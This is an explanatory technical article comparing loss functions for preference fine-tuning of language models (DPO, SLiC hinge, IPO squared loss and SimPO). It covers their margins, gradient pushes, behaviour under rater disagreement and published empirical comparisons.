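# Loss functions for preference fine-tuning: what they do to margins and to generated text

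## What does a preference loss measure?

Preference fine-tuning is a stage of language model training that usually comes after a model has learned to predict text and follow instructions. The training data are pairs of responses to the same prompt, with the better response in each pair labeled. A loss function turns the model's current treatment of a pair into a single number, and training adjusts the model's parameters to lower that number. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2026) describes this stage as mostly a matter of style and of preferences that people find hard to quantify.

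Most preference losses depend on the margin, which is how much higher the model scores the better response than the worse one. Different ways of scoring responses can rank the same pair in opposite orders. Scoring text written by others well also doesn't guarantee that the model will generate good text.

### How a model scores a response

A language model works in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a prompt x and the tokens so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token. The probability of a whole response y with n tokens is the product of these:

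π(y | x) = π(y₁ | x) × π(y₂ | x, y₁) × … × π(yₙ | x, y₁, …, yₙ₋₁)

π stands for the policy, the term for the model being trained. The last token is normally a special marker that ends the response, so the model assigns a probability to stopping as it does to any other token.

Multiplying hundreds of small numbers is awkward, so practitioners add their logarithms instead. If a response has three tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.2 and 0.9, the product is 0.09, and the natural logarithms −0.69, −1.61 and −0.11 add up to −2.41. The unit is the nat, and if two responses differ by one nat, one is e (about 2.7) times as likely as the other. No probability exceeds 1, so another token can't raise the sum. Long responses therefore tend to have very low log-probabilities even when every word is a sensible choice.

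A preference pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen and the other rejected. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, a common source, holds 170,000 dialogues that each end in two model-written responses and a human verdict. In newer datasets, a strong language model often picks the chosen response instead. The label usually doesn't show how strongly raters agreed. Chen, Malladi and colleagues (2024) point out in *Preference Learning Algorithms Do Not Learn Preference Rankings* that most datasets rely on a single rater or publish only the aggregate verdict, so a pair on which raters split 55 to 45 looks the same as a unanimous one.

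### From pairs to a better model

The simplest way to use preference data is to ignore the rejected responses. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) minimises −log π(y | x) on good responses, which is the pretraining loss applied to the response but not the prompt. It teaches the model to produce text of a certain kind, but not which of two plausible responses is better. When Chen and colleagues fine-tuned several models on chosen responses alone, the models barely improved at ranking chosen responses above rejected ones. Preference training usually starts from the SFT model and uses a frozen copy of it as the reference model.

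Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) does use both responses, in two steps. Developers first train a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a response and returns one number r(x, y). The Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952 for paired comparisons of any kind, connects these numbers to the labels:

P(chosen beats rejected) = σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)), with σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

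If two responses have equal rewards, the predicted probability that a rater prefers either one is 50%. If one reward is higher by 2, the probability that a rater prefers that response is 88%. Adding the same constant to both rewards doesn't change these probabilities. Training minimises −log σ(gap) over the dataset, where the gap is the preferred response's reward minus the rejected response's. This assumes one number per response is enough to predict preferences, which fails if raters prefer A to B, B to C and C to A.

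In the second step the policy writes responses, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy to maximise

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ ref)

The first term is the expected reward of the policy's own responses. The second is a penalty for moving away from the reference model, and β sets its strength. The distance from the reference model is measured by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log[π(y | x) / ref(y | x)] over responses sampled from the policy. Without the penalty, the policy can start to produce text on which the reward model is no longer accurate, or give only a single high-scoring answer.

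This procedure needs several models in memory and constant sampling from the policy. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, found a way around both the reward model and the sampling. Their derivation starts from the fact that the penalised objective has an exact solution for any given reward:

opt(y | x) = ref(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is whatever constant makes the probabilities add up to 1. To check the solution, one can rewrite the objective as −β · KL(π ‖ opt) + β · log Z(x). The second term does not depend on the policy, and the first is largest when the divergence is zero, that is, when π equals opt. Solving for the reward gives

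r(x, y) = β · log[opt(y | x) / ref(y | x)] + β · log Z(x)

Nobody can compute Z(x) in practice, since it is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley-Terry formula needs only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and there Z(x) cancels. What remains expresses the probability of the label through the optimal policy and the reference model. Putting the trainable policy π in the place of opt and taking the negative logarithm yields the loss of direct preference optimisation (DPO):

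loss = −log σ(βρ)

ρ = log[π(chosen) / ref(chosen)] − log[π(rejected) / ref(rejected)]

The reference-adjusted margin, ρ, is how much more the policy has raised the log-probability of the chosen response than that of the rejected one since training began. At the first step the policy and the reference model are identical, so ρ is 0 and the loss is log 2, about 0.693, for every pair.

In the derivation, β set the penalty for drifting from the reference model. In the loss, it converts ρ, measured in nats, into log-odds of preference. If nine raters in ten prefer the chosen response, the ideal βρ is log 9, about 2.2. The ideal ρ is then 22 nats at β = 0.1, the default of Rafailov and colleagues, and 4.4 nats at β = 0.5, which they used for summarisation. A smaller β therefore requires larger changes in probability. For a truly unanimous preference, the ideal ρ is infinite at any β.

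DPO spread quickly because it takes little compute. Lambert lists Zephyr-β, Llama 3 Instruct and Tülu 3 among the models that used it or a variant, but notes that reinforcement learning tends to perform slightly better in controlled comparisons.

The derivation describes only the optimal policy, and real training stops short of it. In *Generalized Preference Optimization*, Tang, Guo and colleagues (2024) write the common losses as f(βρ), with a different function f for each method. They prove for the whole family that the best possible policy under the loss is also the best under the penalised objective with a matching reward. During training, however, the KL penalty in RLHF is computed on text that the policy generates, whereas ρ depends only on the two responses in the dataset. Tang and colleagues show that these two forms of restraint generally differ. For example, if the policy lowers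 the log-probability of both responses by the same amount, neither ρ nor the loss changes.

### One pair, three margins

Besides ρ, two other margins are common. The raw margin is log π(chosen) − log π(rejected), with no reference model. The per-token margin divides each log-probability by the length of its response before subtracting. SimPO, a variant of DPO, trains on this margin.

This example uses an invented preference pair, partway through training. The chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20. All log-probabilities are in nats.

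| | Chosen | Rejected | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Policy log-probability | −52 | −34 | −18 (raw margin) |
| Reference log-probability | −58 | −36 | −22 |
| Policy minus reference | +6 | +2 | +4 (ρ) |
| Policy log-probability per token | −1.30 | −1.70 | +0.40 (per-token margin) |

The policy ranks the two responses in the wrong order by the raw margin, since it is e¹⁸, or about 66 million, times as likely to write the rejected response word for word as the chosen one. It ranks them correctly by the per-token margin and by ρ. These two measures can also disagree. If the reference model had assigned log-probabilities of −55 to the chosen response and −41 to the rejected one, ρ would be 3 − 7 = −4, but the raw and per-token margins would be unchanged because they depend only on the policy.

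The DPO loss falls as ρ rises. With β = 0.1, the pair in the table has a loss of 0.513, down from 0.693, so training appears to be working. Chen and colleagues showed that if the reference model favours the rejected response by c nats, the policy ranks the pair correctly only once the loss is at or below −log σ(βc). For this pair c is 22, so the threshold is 0.105. If nine in ten raters prefer the chosen response, the ideal ρ is 22, which would bring the raw margin to almost zero. Even a perfectly trained policy would then give the two responses about equal probability.

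Real training runs show a similar pattern. Chen and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B, a small open model, with DPO on Anthropic's data. At the point of lowest validation loss, training had corrected fewer than 10% of the training pairs that the reference model ranked wrongly. Most of the fall in the loss came from pairs that were already in the right order.

Chen and colleagues favour the raw margin because users receive text sampled from π, not from the ratio π/ref. That seems right, but raw margins are biased against longer responses, and chosen responses are usually longer. Dividing by length removes much of this bias, but the resulting score no longer corresponds to any known way of sampling. For following a DPO run, ρ is the natural choice because the loss acts on it. The "rewards" that training code logs already include β, so a logged reward margin of 0.4 at β = 0.1 is a ρ of 4 nats.

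### Scoring given text and judging written text

Most of the numbers on a training dashboard are computed from supplied responses rather than the model's own. Validation loss is the average preference loss on pairs held out of training, and the average margin is computed on the same pairs. Ranking accuracy is the share of those pairs in which the chosen response gets the higher score, so, like the margin, it depends on how the score is defined. On one validation set, Chen and colleagues measured a ranking accuracy of 42% for Zephyr-7B-DPO with raw log-probabilities and 54% with per-token ones. The version based on ρ is called reward accuracy, and it can be high while the accuracy based on raw log-probabilities is low, as the pair in the table suggests.

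Computing these numbers doesn't require generating any text. The policy assigns the two responses in the table a combined probability of roughly two in a quadrillion. Nearly all of its probability is on other responses, and we have to sample from the policy to see what they are.

Win rate is the usual measure for sampled text. A judge compares the model's answer to each prompt with an answer from another source, and the win rate is the share of prompts on which the judge prefers the model's answer. *Preference learning made easy* (2025) offers a proof that win rate is the only evaluation of a generative model that preference data alone can justify, and recommends using it to choose among saved checkpoints when training with DPO and related methods.

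A win rate depends on the opponent, the judge and the sampling temperature, a setting that controls how often the model departs from its most likely next token. Rafailov and colleagues compared model summaries of Reddit posts with human-written ones, using GPT-4 as the judge. At temperature 0, DPO won about 61% of the time and PPO, the standard reinforcement learning algorithm, won 57%. PPO lost much of its quality at higher temperatures. To check the judge, they also had both people and GPT-4 compare DPO summaries directly with PPO summaries. People preferred DPO's in 58% of cases. GPT-4 preferred them in 47% when the prompt asked only which summary covered the important points better, and in 54% when the prompt also asked for concision, so the change in wording reversed the winner. On single comparisons, GPT-4 agreed with a person 67 to 70% of the time, depending on the prompt, while two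 people agreed with each other 65% of the time. By that standard, GPT-4 is a usable judge.

The reversal occurred because, with the simpler prompt, GPT-4 preferred longer and more repetitive summaries than people did. A win rate can therefore hide faults such as repetition, so it helps to measure some properties directly: the length of each output in tokens, the share of outputs that are empty or reach the length limit without an end marker, and the share of word sequences in an output that have already occurred in it. These counts are crude and can't be used to distinguish a good answer from a dull one, but they don't depend on a judge's taste and take almost no work to compute once the samples exist.

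## How do the hinge, logistic and squared losses differ?

If only the order of two responses matters, the obvious loss is 1 for a pair that the policy ranks wrongly and 0 for a pair that it ranks correctly. Training can't use that loss. It is flat everywhere except at a single jump, so its slope never indicates which way to move. Classification has the same problem, and statisticians long ago settled on sloping curves as stand-ins for the jump. Tang and colleagues observed that three well-known preference losses are three of these curves, applied to the reference-adjusted margin ρ. Writing u for βρ, they are:

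| Loss | f(u) | Slope f′(u) | Method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hinge | max(0, 1 − u) | −1 below u = 1, 0 above | SLiC (sequence likelihood calibration) |
| Logistic | log(1 + exp(−u)) | −1 / (1 + exp(u)) | DPO |
| Squared | (u − 1)² | 2(u − 1) | IPO (identity preference optimisation) |

The logistic row is the DPO loss from the previous section in another notation, since −log σ(u) equals log(1 + exp(−u)).

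### How hard each loss pushes

For one pair, a step of gradient descent changes the model's parameters in proportion to

−β · f′(βρ) · [∇ log π(chosen) − ∇ log π(rejected)]

where ∇ stands for the direction in parameter space that raises a quantity fastest. The reference model is frozen, so its probabilities drop out of the bracket, although they still affect ρ. The bracket doesn't depend on f either. On a single pair, then, all three losses move the parameters in the same direction and differ only in the number in front of the bracket. The size of that number is the push. Over a whole dataset, the pushes determine how much each pair counts.

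At the start of training u is 0 for every pair, and the push is β for the hinge, β/2 for the logistic loss and 2β for the squared loss. Most language model training uses optimisers of the Adam family, which rescale updates by the recent size of the gradient, so these constants matter less than they seem to. This table therefore compares each push with its own starting value. A minus sign means that the loss pushes the margin back down.

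| u = βρ | Hinge | Logistic | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 1 | 1.91 | 4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 0.76 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.54 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.24 | −1 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.013 | −4 |

At u = −3 the policy has moved clearly towards the rejected response. The hinge gives such a pair the same push as any other pair below the target. The logistic push is almost twice its starting value and can never exceed twice that value. The squared push is four times its starting value and keeps growing in proportion to the distance from the target. Some pairs end up far on the wrong side because their labels are wrong, and the squared loss gives these the most weight.

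The hinge and squared losses both have a target margin of u = 1, which equals 1/β in nats of ρ. The push from each loss reaches zero there, abruptly for the hinge loss and gradually for the squared loss. The logistic loss's push at u = 1 is still more than half of what it was at the start.

Once a pair's margin passes the target of 1/β, the hinge loss stops training on that pair unless updates on other pairs bring its margin back below the target. The squared loss instead lowers the margin towards the target, and at u = 2 it pushes down as hard as it pushed up at the start of training. It therefore penalizes a pair for being ranked correctly by too wide a margin. This is an odd way to learn a ranking, but it keeps the policy close to the reference model on the responses in the dataset, which is how Tang and colleagues interpret it. They also tested a truncated version, max(0, 1 − u)², which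 matches the squared loss up to the target and is zero beyond it.

β does two jobs in all of this. It multiplies the whole gradient, and it also sets how far ρ must move before the push changes. A small β keeps a logistic push alive over a wide range of margins, and a large one makes it fade quickly. Li, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Linear-DPO*, found this coupling troublesome enough in image generators to remove β from the multiplier.

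Published values of β for IPO can't always be compared directly, because two versions of the formula are in use. The version above has its target at ρ = 1/β. Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues (2025), in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, write the loss as (ρ − 1/(2β))², which halves the target. At β = 0.1 the targets are 10 and 5 nats.

### Two losses under the name SLiC

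The hinge loss in the table is not the one that first carried the name SLiC in work on human preferences. Zhao, Joshi and colleagues (2023), in *SLiC-HF*, trained on

max(0, δ − log π(chosen) + log π(rejected)) − λ · log π(target response)

with δ set to 1. The first term is a hinge on the raw margin. It contains no reference model and no β, so the target is 1 nat of raw log-probability. The other term is an SFT term with weight λ. Its target response is either the answer from the supervised dataset or the best of several samples from the model, as picked by a separate ranking or reward model. The SFT term keeps the policy near its starting point without a second copy of the weights in memory. It also keeps acting on the model after the hinge has gone flat, so a pair that has reached its target doesn't leave training altogether.

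Later papers used the name SLiC for a modified loss. Tang and colleagues define SLiC as max(0, 1 − βρ) and say they omit the supervised part. Lu, Chan and colleagues (2024) used the same reference-adjusted hinge, also under the name SLiC, in their training code for *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models*.

The change makes a large difference to individual pairs. In the invented pair from the previous section, the rejected response's log-probability was 22 nats higher than the chosen one's under the reference model and 18 nats higher under the policy partway through training, so ρ was 4. The raw hinge goes flat at a raw margin of +1, which the policy would reach only after gaining 23 nats on the reference model. The reference-adjusted hinge with β = 0.1 goes flat after a gain of 10 nats, when the policy is still about 160,000 times as likely to write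 the rejected response as the chosen one.

If the reference model had instead favoured the chosen response by 22 nats, the raw hinge would be flat from the first step, but the adjusted hinge would not be flat until the margin had grown by another 10 nats. This is because the adjusted hinge measures improvement over the starting model rather than the final ranking, as the raw hinge does. The raw margins of ordinary pairs can easily be tens of nats in either direction, so a target of 1 nat requires little more than the correct order.

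### SimPO's shifted logistic loss

SimPO, which Meng and colleagues proposed in *SimPO* (2024), keeps the logistic curve but changes what goes into it:

loss = −log σ(βm − γ)

m = log π(chosen) / (length of chosen) − log π(rejected) / (length of rejected)

Here m is the per-token margin and γ is a positive target margin. *RainbowPO* (2024) notes in its comparison of methods that earlier losses had already trained without a reference model and divided by length, and that this loss added the constant γ.

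The target is weaker here than in the hinge loss. Subtracting γ shifts the logistic curve to the right, so the push starts to fade at a larger margin. When βm reaches γ, the push is half its maximum, and it keeps declining from there without reaching zero. The invented pair has a per-token margin of 0.40. With illustrative values of β = 2 and γ = 1, βm − γ is −0.2 and the push is 55% of its maximum. Without γ, it would be 31%.

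The β of SimPO is on a different scale from the β of DPO, because SimPO divides each response's log-probability by its length in tokens before multiplying by β. For two responses of 182 tokens each, a SimPO β of 2 has the same effect as a β of 0.011 applied to the total log-probabilities. *SimPO* reports that a β as large as 10 helped in some settings, including one with Llama 3 Instruct, which corresponds to only 0.055 at this length.

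Dividing by length also changes how hard the loss pushes on each response. DPO pushes the chosen response's log-probability up and the rejected one's down equally hard. SimPO divides each push by the length of the response, so in the invented pair, where the chosen response has 40 tokens and the rejected one has 20, it pushes the rejected response down twice as hard as it pushes the chosen one up.

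### Where the push ends

The hinge loss has an exact stopping margin but the logistic loss doesn't, so we need a convention for it, such as the point where the push, 1/(1 + exp(u)), has fallen to about 1% of its starting value. The push starts at 0.5 and falls to 0.005 at u = log 199, or about 5.3. We can round this to u = 5, where 1.3% of the starting push remains. With β = 0.1, u = 5 corresponds to ρ = 50 nats.

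Margins are easier to picture in nats per token, so the table gives stopping margins for a pair whose responses are each 182 tokens long, about a few short paragraphs of English.

| Loss | Kind of margin | Total, in nats | Per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF hinge, target 1 | Raw | 1 | 0.0055 |
| Reference-adjusted hinge, β = 0.1 | Relative to reference | 10 | 0.055 |
| Squared, β = 0.1 | Relative to reference | 10 | 0.055 |
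| Logistic (DPO), β = 0.1 | Relative to reference | about 50 | 0.27 |
| SimPO, β = 2, γ = 1 | Per token | about 540 | 3.0 |

The SLiC-HF hinge goes flat once the average token of the chosen response is about 0.5% more probable than the average token of the rejected one (using geometric averages). The reference-adjusted hinge goes flat once the ratio between the two averages is 5.6% above its value under the reference model, and DPO keeps a noticeable push until the ratio is about a third above that value. In the SimPO row, which starts from a margin of zero, the ratio would have to reach 20 before the push faded, which no sensible run would do, so at these settings the push hardly fades.

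A stopping margin is the margin at which a loss would stop pushing on a pair, but training may end long before the pair reaches it. Suppose, as a rough model, that a pair's margin rises at a rate proportional to its logistic push and that other pairs don't affect it. The time to reach a given u is then proportional to u + exp(u) − 1. Reaching u = 1 takes 2.7 units of time, and reaching u = 5 takes 152, about 56 times as long. Beyond that, each step of 1 in u takes nearly three times as long as the one before. Under the hinge loss, the push is constant up to the target, so the margin rises linearly and then stops.

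### When raters disagree

So far every label has been taken as correct. Suppose instead that raters prefer response A to response B with probability p, and that the training data contain labels in both directions in that proportion. If u is β times the margin of A over B, the average loss is

p · f(u) + (1 − p) · f(−u)

The best margin makes this as small as possible. For the logistic loss, setting the slope to zero gives p · σ(−u) = (1 − p) · σ(u), which means σ(u) = p. The best ρ is therefore log(p / (1 − p)) / β, the ideal already given for DPO. For the squared loss, the slope is 2[u − (2p − 1)], so the best ρ is (2p − 1)/β.

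The hinge behaves differently because its slope is constant between corners. Between u = −1 and u = 1, raising u by a small amount lowers the average loss at a rate of 2p − 1, which is positive whenever p is above one half. Past u = 1 the labels for A contribute nothing more, while the labels for B still add 1 − p for every unit. The minimum is at the corner, u = 1, whatever the value of p between one half and 1. The best ρ is 1/β. These are the results in nats at β = 0.1:

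| Share of raters preferring A | Logistic | Hinge | Squared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.1 | 10 | 2 |
| 0.73 | 9.9 | 10 | 4.6 |
| 1 | no limit | 10 or more | 10 |

The hinge loss therefore discards the strength of the preference. It requires a margin of 10 nats whether 51% or 99% of raters prefer the same response. The logistic loss retains all of that information if the Bradley-Terry model holds. The squared loss also retains it, on a scale that can't exceed 1/β. According to Tang and colleagues, the reward that the squared loss recovers is, up to a constant, the probability that a response beats a random response from the data. This interpretation doesn't depend on the Bradley-Terry model.

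The logistic and hinge losses have nearly the same best margin at 73% agreement (p = 0.73), because σ(1) is 0.731. At lower agreement, DPO's logistic loss has a smaller best margin than the hinge loss, and at higher agreement it has a larger one. At 90% agreement, the best margin is 22 nats for the logistic loss and 8 nats for the squared loss.

At p = 1, no labels favour the other response. The gradient of the logistic loss becomes tiny but never reaches zero, so a larger margin always gives a slightly lower loss, and no margin is optimal at any β. Tang and colleagues illustrate this with an example from the original IPO work. There are three possible responses, each with a probability of one third under the reference model, and the data always rank the first above the other two, and the second above the third. Under the logistic loss, the probability of the first response climbs towards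 100%.

The hinge and squared losses stop sooner than the logistic loss in this example, but whether that matters depends on β. At β = 1, the squared loss reaches its minimum when the first response has a probability of 56%, and the hinge goes flat at 67%. At β = 0.1, the squared loss reaches its minimum at 99.9%. A finite target therefore guarantees a finite margin in nats, but the policy can still give the same answer almost every time.

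Tang and colleagues add that the logistic loss behaves reasonably well in practice because real preferences are almost never unanimous. But the data may not reflect the raters' disagreement, since a contested pair usually has a single label. A large model trained for several passes can learn such pairs individually, as if the raters had been unanimous. The values in the table apply when the model has to treat similar pairs alike, so that conflicting labels average out. Zhao's monograph on deep learning theory, *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), makes the related point that the logistic loss can keep widening margins when the labels are nearly separable, and presents IPO's finite target as the way to avoid this.

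SimPO behaves like the logistic loss at p = 1 and raises the best margin everywhere else. With γ = 1, the best βm is 0.73 when 60% of raters prefer A, compared with 0.41 without γ, and 1.64 instead of 0.99 when 73% do. As agreement becomes nearly unanimous, the increase approaches γ. *Failure Modes of Maximum Entropy RLHF* (2025) presents γ as part of the Bradley-Terry formula, with a preference probability of σ(reward difference − γ). This can't literally be a probability of preference, because for two equally good responses and γ = 1, it gives each a 27% chance of beating the other, and the two chances sum to 54% instead of 100%. γ makes more sense as a way to widen margins than as a claim about how raters behave.

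### What happened when researchers compared them

Despite their different loss curves, the losses produced mostly similar models in experiments by Tang and colleagues. The team trained models to summarise text and measured quality using a preference model with 11 billion parameters in place of human judges. For each loss, they tried a range of values for β, trained for 20,000 steps and measured quality every 2,000. Quality rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point, a common pattern when a model optimises an imperfect measure for too long. The curves of quality against distance were similar for all the losses, peaking at similar heights and distances.

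The best β did differ between losses, and was near 1 for the squared and truncated squared losses and near 10 for most of the others. Part of the reason is that, at the start of training, when u is small, the logistic loss is close to log 2 − u/2 + u²/8. This parabola has its minimum at u = 2, so DPO starts out behaving like a squared loss with twice the target, and needs about twice the β to keep the policy equally close to the reference model. This explains only a factor of two, whereas the observed factor was about ten. The best β also depended on the evaluation. In a second comparison, with a prompted language model as the judge, every loss did best with β between 0.1 and 1. The losses again performed about equally, and the choice of β mattered more than the choice of loss.

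Lu and colleagues got less clear results in the same year. They had GPT-4 write new preference losses as code, trained a 7-billion-parameter Gemma model with each one, and gave GPT-4 the model's score before asking for the next loss. The scores came from MT-Bench, in which GPT-4 marks answers to two-turn questions out of 10. DPO scored 7.888 and the reference-adjusted hinge scored 7.881. A publicly released DPO model built with nominally the same recipe scored 7.810, so the gap between the two DPO models was larger than the gap between DPO and the hinge.

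Several of the roughly 100 proposals were blends of the hinge and logistic losses. Two of these scored 7.953 and 7.931 on MT-Bench, higher than either loss alone. On AlpacaEval 2.0, which compares single answers with those of GPT-4, one of the two reached a length-controlled win rate of 15.6%, against 12.8% for DPO and 13.2% for the plain hinge. The other reached 13.6%, within the margin of error of the hinge's score. A third blend scored slightly above DPO on MT-Bench but reached only 10.7% on AlpacaEval. The proposal with the highest MT-Bench score overall also fell below DPO on AlpacaEval. Picking the best of 100 candidates on one benchmark favours those that scored well by chance, so the small leads on MT-Bench are weak evidence of a better loss.

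The hinge clearly lost only on summarisation. Against human-written summaries, DPO won 88% of comparisons and the hinge 83%. After a correction for length, these win rates fell to 83% and 63%, which suggests that longer outputs had helped the hinge. But Lu and colleagues ran the search at a single β of 0.05, with the other settings carried over from a DPO recipe. Tang and colleagues had shown that the losses need different values of β, so the gap may reflect the shared settings rather than the losses themselves.

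DiscoPOP, the loss that Lu and colleagues singled out, shows that the shape of a loss can be a poor guide to its results. It changes from the logistic loss to an exponential one as u passes through zero. Differentiating the published formula gives a slope of about +0.8 at u = 0, so each pair is first pushed in the wrong direction. Tang and colleagues had required any valid loss to have a negative slope there. DiscoPOP still beat DPO on AlpacaEval, with a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. The flaw did show at a β of 0.01, when a small model being trained to write positive film reviews got stuck writing mostly negative ones. Lu and colleagues suspect that the margins were trapped in a dip in the loss curve on the negative side of zero.

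These 2024 experiments did not show whether careful tuning would make the losses perform similarly on tasks harder than summarisation. Gorbatovski and colleagues tested this with eight losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO but no hinge, trying at least six values of β and four learning rates for each. On Reddit summaries from a 3-billion-parameter Llama model, GPT-4o preferred the model's output 91.2% of the time for DPO, 91.4% for IPO and 91.6% for SimPO. With 500 test prompts, each figure has a standard error above one percentage point, so the three are indistinguishable. Supervised fine-tuning alone had reached 35.6%. *SimPO* had claimed consistent gains over existing methods, but Gorbatovski and colleagues conclude that many such reported advantages disappear once every method gets the same tuning.

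Results did differ between pairwise and pointwise losses. Four of the eight losses, including DPO, IPO and SimPO, are pairwise, so they depend only on the difference between the chosen and rejected responses' scores. The other four are pointwise. They raise the chosen response's score and lower the rejected one's separately, regardless of the gap between them. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model trained on general instructions scored between 19.0% and 21.5% on ArenaHard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, with the pairwise losses, and between 13.5% and 17.3% with the pointwise ones. A 7-billion-parameter Mistral model showed the same separation on every measure, but the two groups overlapped with the 3-billion-parameter Llama.

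Their explanation is that a pointwise loss keeps raising one score and lowering the other even when the model already ranks a pair well. This can shift all the scores for a prompt without improving their order, and may use up capacity that harder pairs need. A pairwise loss gives no incentive for such a shift. They describe this explanation as a hypothesis, supported by small controlled experiments and measurements on real data. The hinge loss is also pairwise, so it would be expected to belong with the stronger group. However, the evidence from tuned hinge runs still comes from Tang and colleagues' summarisation experiments, which used the reference-adjusted version, without the raw margin or the SFT term of SLiC-HF.

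## Why can training end with small margins?

A preference-tuning run can finish with a loss well below its starting value but margins of only a few nats. In some runs, the margins have reached the loss's target, so the loss no longer drives them up. In others, a larger margin would still lower the loss, but each update barely separates the two responses, or another part of training offsets the gain. A plot of the average margin looks much the same in all these cases, but a higher target would mainly help in the first.

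### Pairs with nothing left to teach

A hinge loss stops increasing a pair's margin once the margin reaches a target, so pairs that start below the target end up just past it. How far past depends on the size of the last step and on updates from other pairs. The target in SLiC-HF is 1 nat of raw log-probability, so a run that has fully minimised the hinge loss can leave many pairs with margins of about 1 nat, and training for longer won't widen them.

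Suppose we train repeatedly on the same four pairs with this hinge, leaving out the SFT term. Pair A starts with a raw margin of 6 nats, so it has already met the target. Pairs B and C gain 0.5 nats per step until they meet it. The two responses in pair D differ by a single word, and D gains only 0.05 nats per step. For simplicity, we assume that no pair affects another.

| Step | A | B | C | D | Pairs below target | Average loss |
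|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0 | −2 | −0.5 | 3 | 1.38 |
| 2 | 6 | 1 | −1 | −0.4 | 2 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 1 | −0.2 | 1 | 0.30 |
| 30 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |

Pair A never contributes to training, and from step 6 to step 30 only D does. The computer still has to process all four pairs to determine which ones contribute. The gradient is an average over the batch, so under plain gradient descent the updates also shrink as pairs drop out, though Adam partly compensates. In a real run, updates on D could reactivate B.

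Under the reference-adjusted hinge with β = 0.1, even pair A would have to gain 10 nats before it dropped out.

DPO's logistic loss gives each pair a weight that starts at one half and shrinks as the margin grows, but never reaches zero. Sasaki and Sato (2026), in *On the Sparsity of Direct Preference Optimization*, added up each pair's weight during training. With 1,000 pairs and two sizes of GPT-2, the top tenth of pairs held about 11% of the total weight early on, close to the 10% of an even split, and 40–44% after 1,000 epochs. Few people train for nearly that long, but Sasaki and Sato also report concentration within three epochs in models with 7 to 8 billion parameters. The pairs that keep their weight are hard for the model to fit, and some of them may be mislabeled.

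### Responses that are nearly the same

Pair D was slow because its two responses had almost the same gradient. Write g_c for the gradient of the chosen response's log-probability and g_r for the rejected one's. For a small step of gradient descent with learning rate η, the pair's own update changes its margin by about

η · β · |f′(βρ)| · ‖g_c − g_r‖²

*A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024) derives this for DPO. The last factor is the squared distance between the two gradients. If both gradients have length 10 and are perpendicular, this factor is 200. If the cosine of the angle between them is 0.95, it falls to 10, and at 0.99 it is 2. Even if the push is at full strength in all three cases, the margin grows a hundred times more slowly at 0.99 than when the gradients are perpendicular.

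Shared text makes the gradients of the two responses similar. If both responses begin with the same 30 tokens, those tokens have the same context, so their gradients are identical and cancel exactly. After the responses diverge, a word that appears in both has a different context in each, so the cancellation is only partial. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues prove, in simplified settings, that the gradients overlap more as the responses share more tokens. In models from 124 million to 9 billion parameters, Sasaki and Sato found that over 90% of the entries in the difference between the gradients were close to zero. This fits the explanation but doesn't prove that cancellation produced the near-zero entries.

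An opening that two responses share cancels from the margin, so if they differ only in their last word, the whole margin has to come from that word. A ρ of 10 nats would then require the ratio between the two words' probabilities to change by a factor of about 22,000. Two completely different responses of 182 tokens can reach the same ρ with an average change of 0.055 nats per token.

### Forces that hold the margin down

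When raters disagree, a small margin can minimize the logistic loss. The reference-adjusted hinge loss still has a target of 10 nats at β = 0.1, but the margin grows more slowly. If only 60% of raters prefer one response, the opposing labels reduce the average gradient to 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 of its full strength, so the margin takes five times as long to reach the target.

An SFT term can also keep margins small. A small SFT step on the chosen response changes the margin in proportion to ‖g_c‖² − g_c · g_r, which is usually positive but turns negative when g_c · g_r exceeds ‖g_c‖². For example, if g_c has length 5, g_r has length 10 and the cosine between them is 0.6, the expression is 25 − 30 = −5, so the step raises the rejected response's log-probability more than the chosen one's. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues often found that the rejected response had the larger gradient, so this case is plausible.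 Even when the SFT term doesn't lower the margin, it uses up part of each update, because Adam and gradient clipping limit the size of the update.

Under the logistic loss, lowering the learning rate reduces ρ less than proportionally. In the rough model used earlier, if a run at β = 0.1 ends with a ρ of 10 nats, halving the learning rate would give 5.8 nats and doubling it would give 15.8. Under a hinge loss that hasn't yet reached its target, halving the learning rate would halve the gain.

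Stopping early matters more for the ranking of pairs. Chen and colleagues trained GPT-2, Pythia 2.8B and Llama 2 7B with DPO, with three random seeds each. Ranking accuracy didn't improve much until long after validation loss had started to rise. The checkpoint people normally keep, the one with the lowest validation loss, therefore comes too early to fix most wrong rankings.

### When the reference model starts out wrong

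Suppose the reference model has a raw margin of −20 nats on some pair, and training with β = 0.1 raises the policy's raw margin to −5. Then ρ is 15 and u is 1.5. The policy is still about 150 (e⁵) times as likely to write the rejected response as the chosen one. Whether further training would keep raising the margin depends on the loss.

| Loss | Value at −20 | Value at −5 | Push at −5, relative to the start |
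|---|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF hinge (raw, target 1) | 21 | 6 | 100% |
| Reference-adjusted hinge | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Logistic (DPO) | 0.69 | 0.20 | 36% |
| Squared | 1 | 0.25 | 50%, downwards |

The reference-adjusted hinge no longer gives a gradient on this pair, and the squared loss pushes the raw margin back down towards −10. DPO keeps raising the margin, and if nothing interferes, the policy will eventually rank the pair correctly. That requires ρ to pass 20, and in the rough model the last 5 nats take about two-thirds as long as the first 15.

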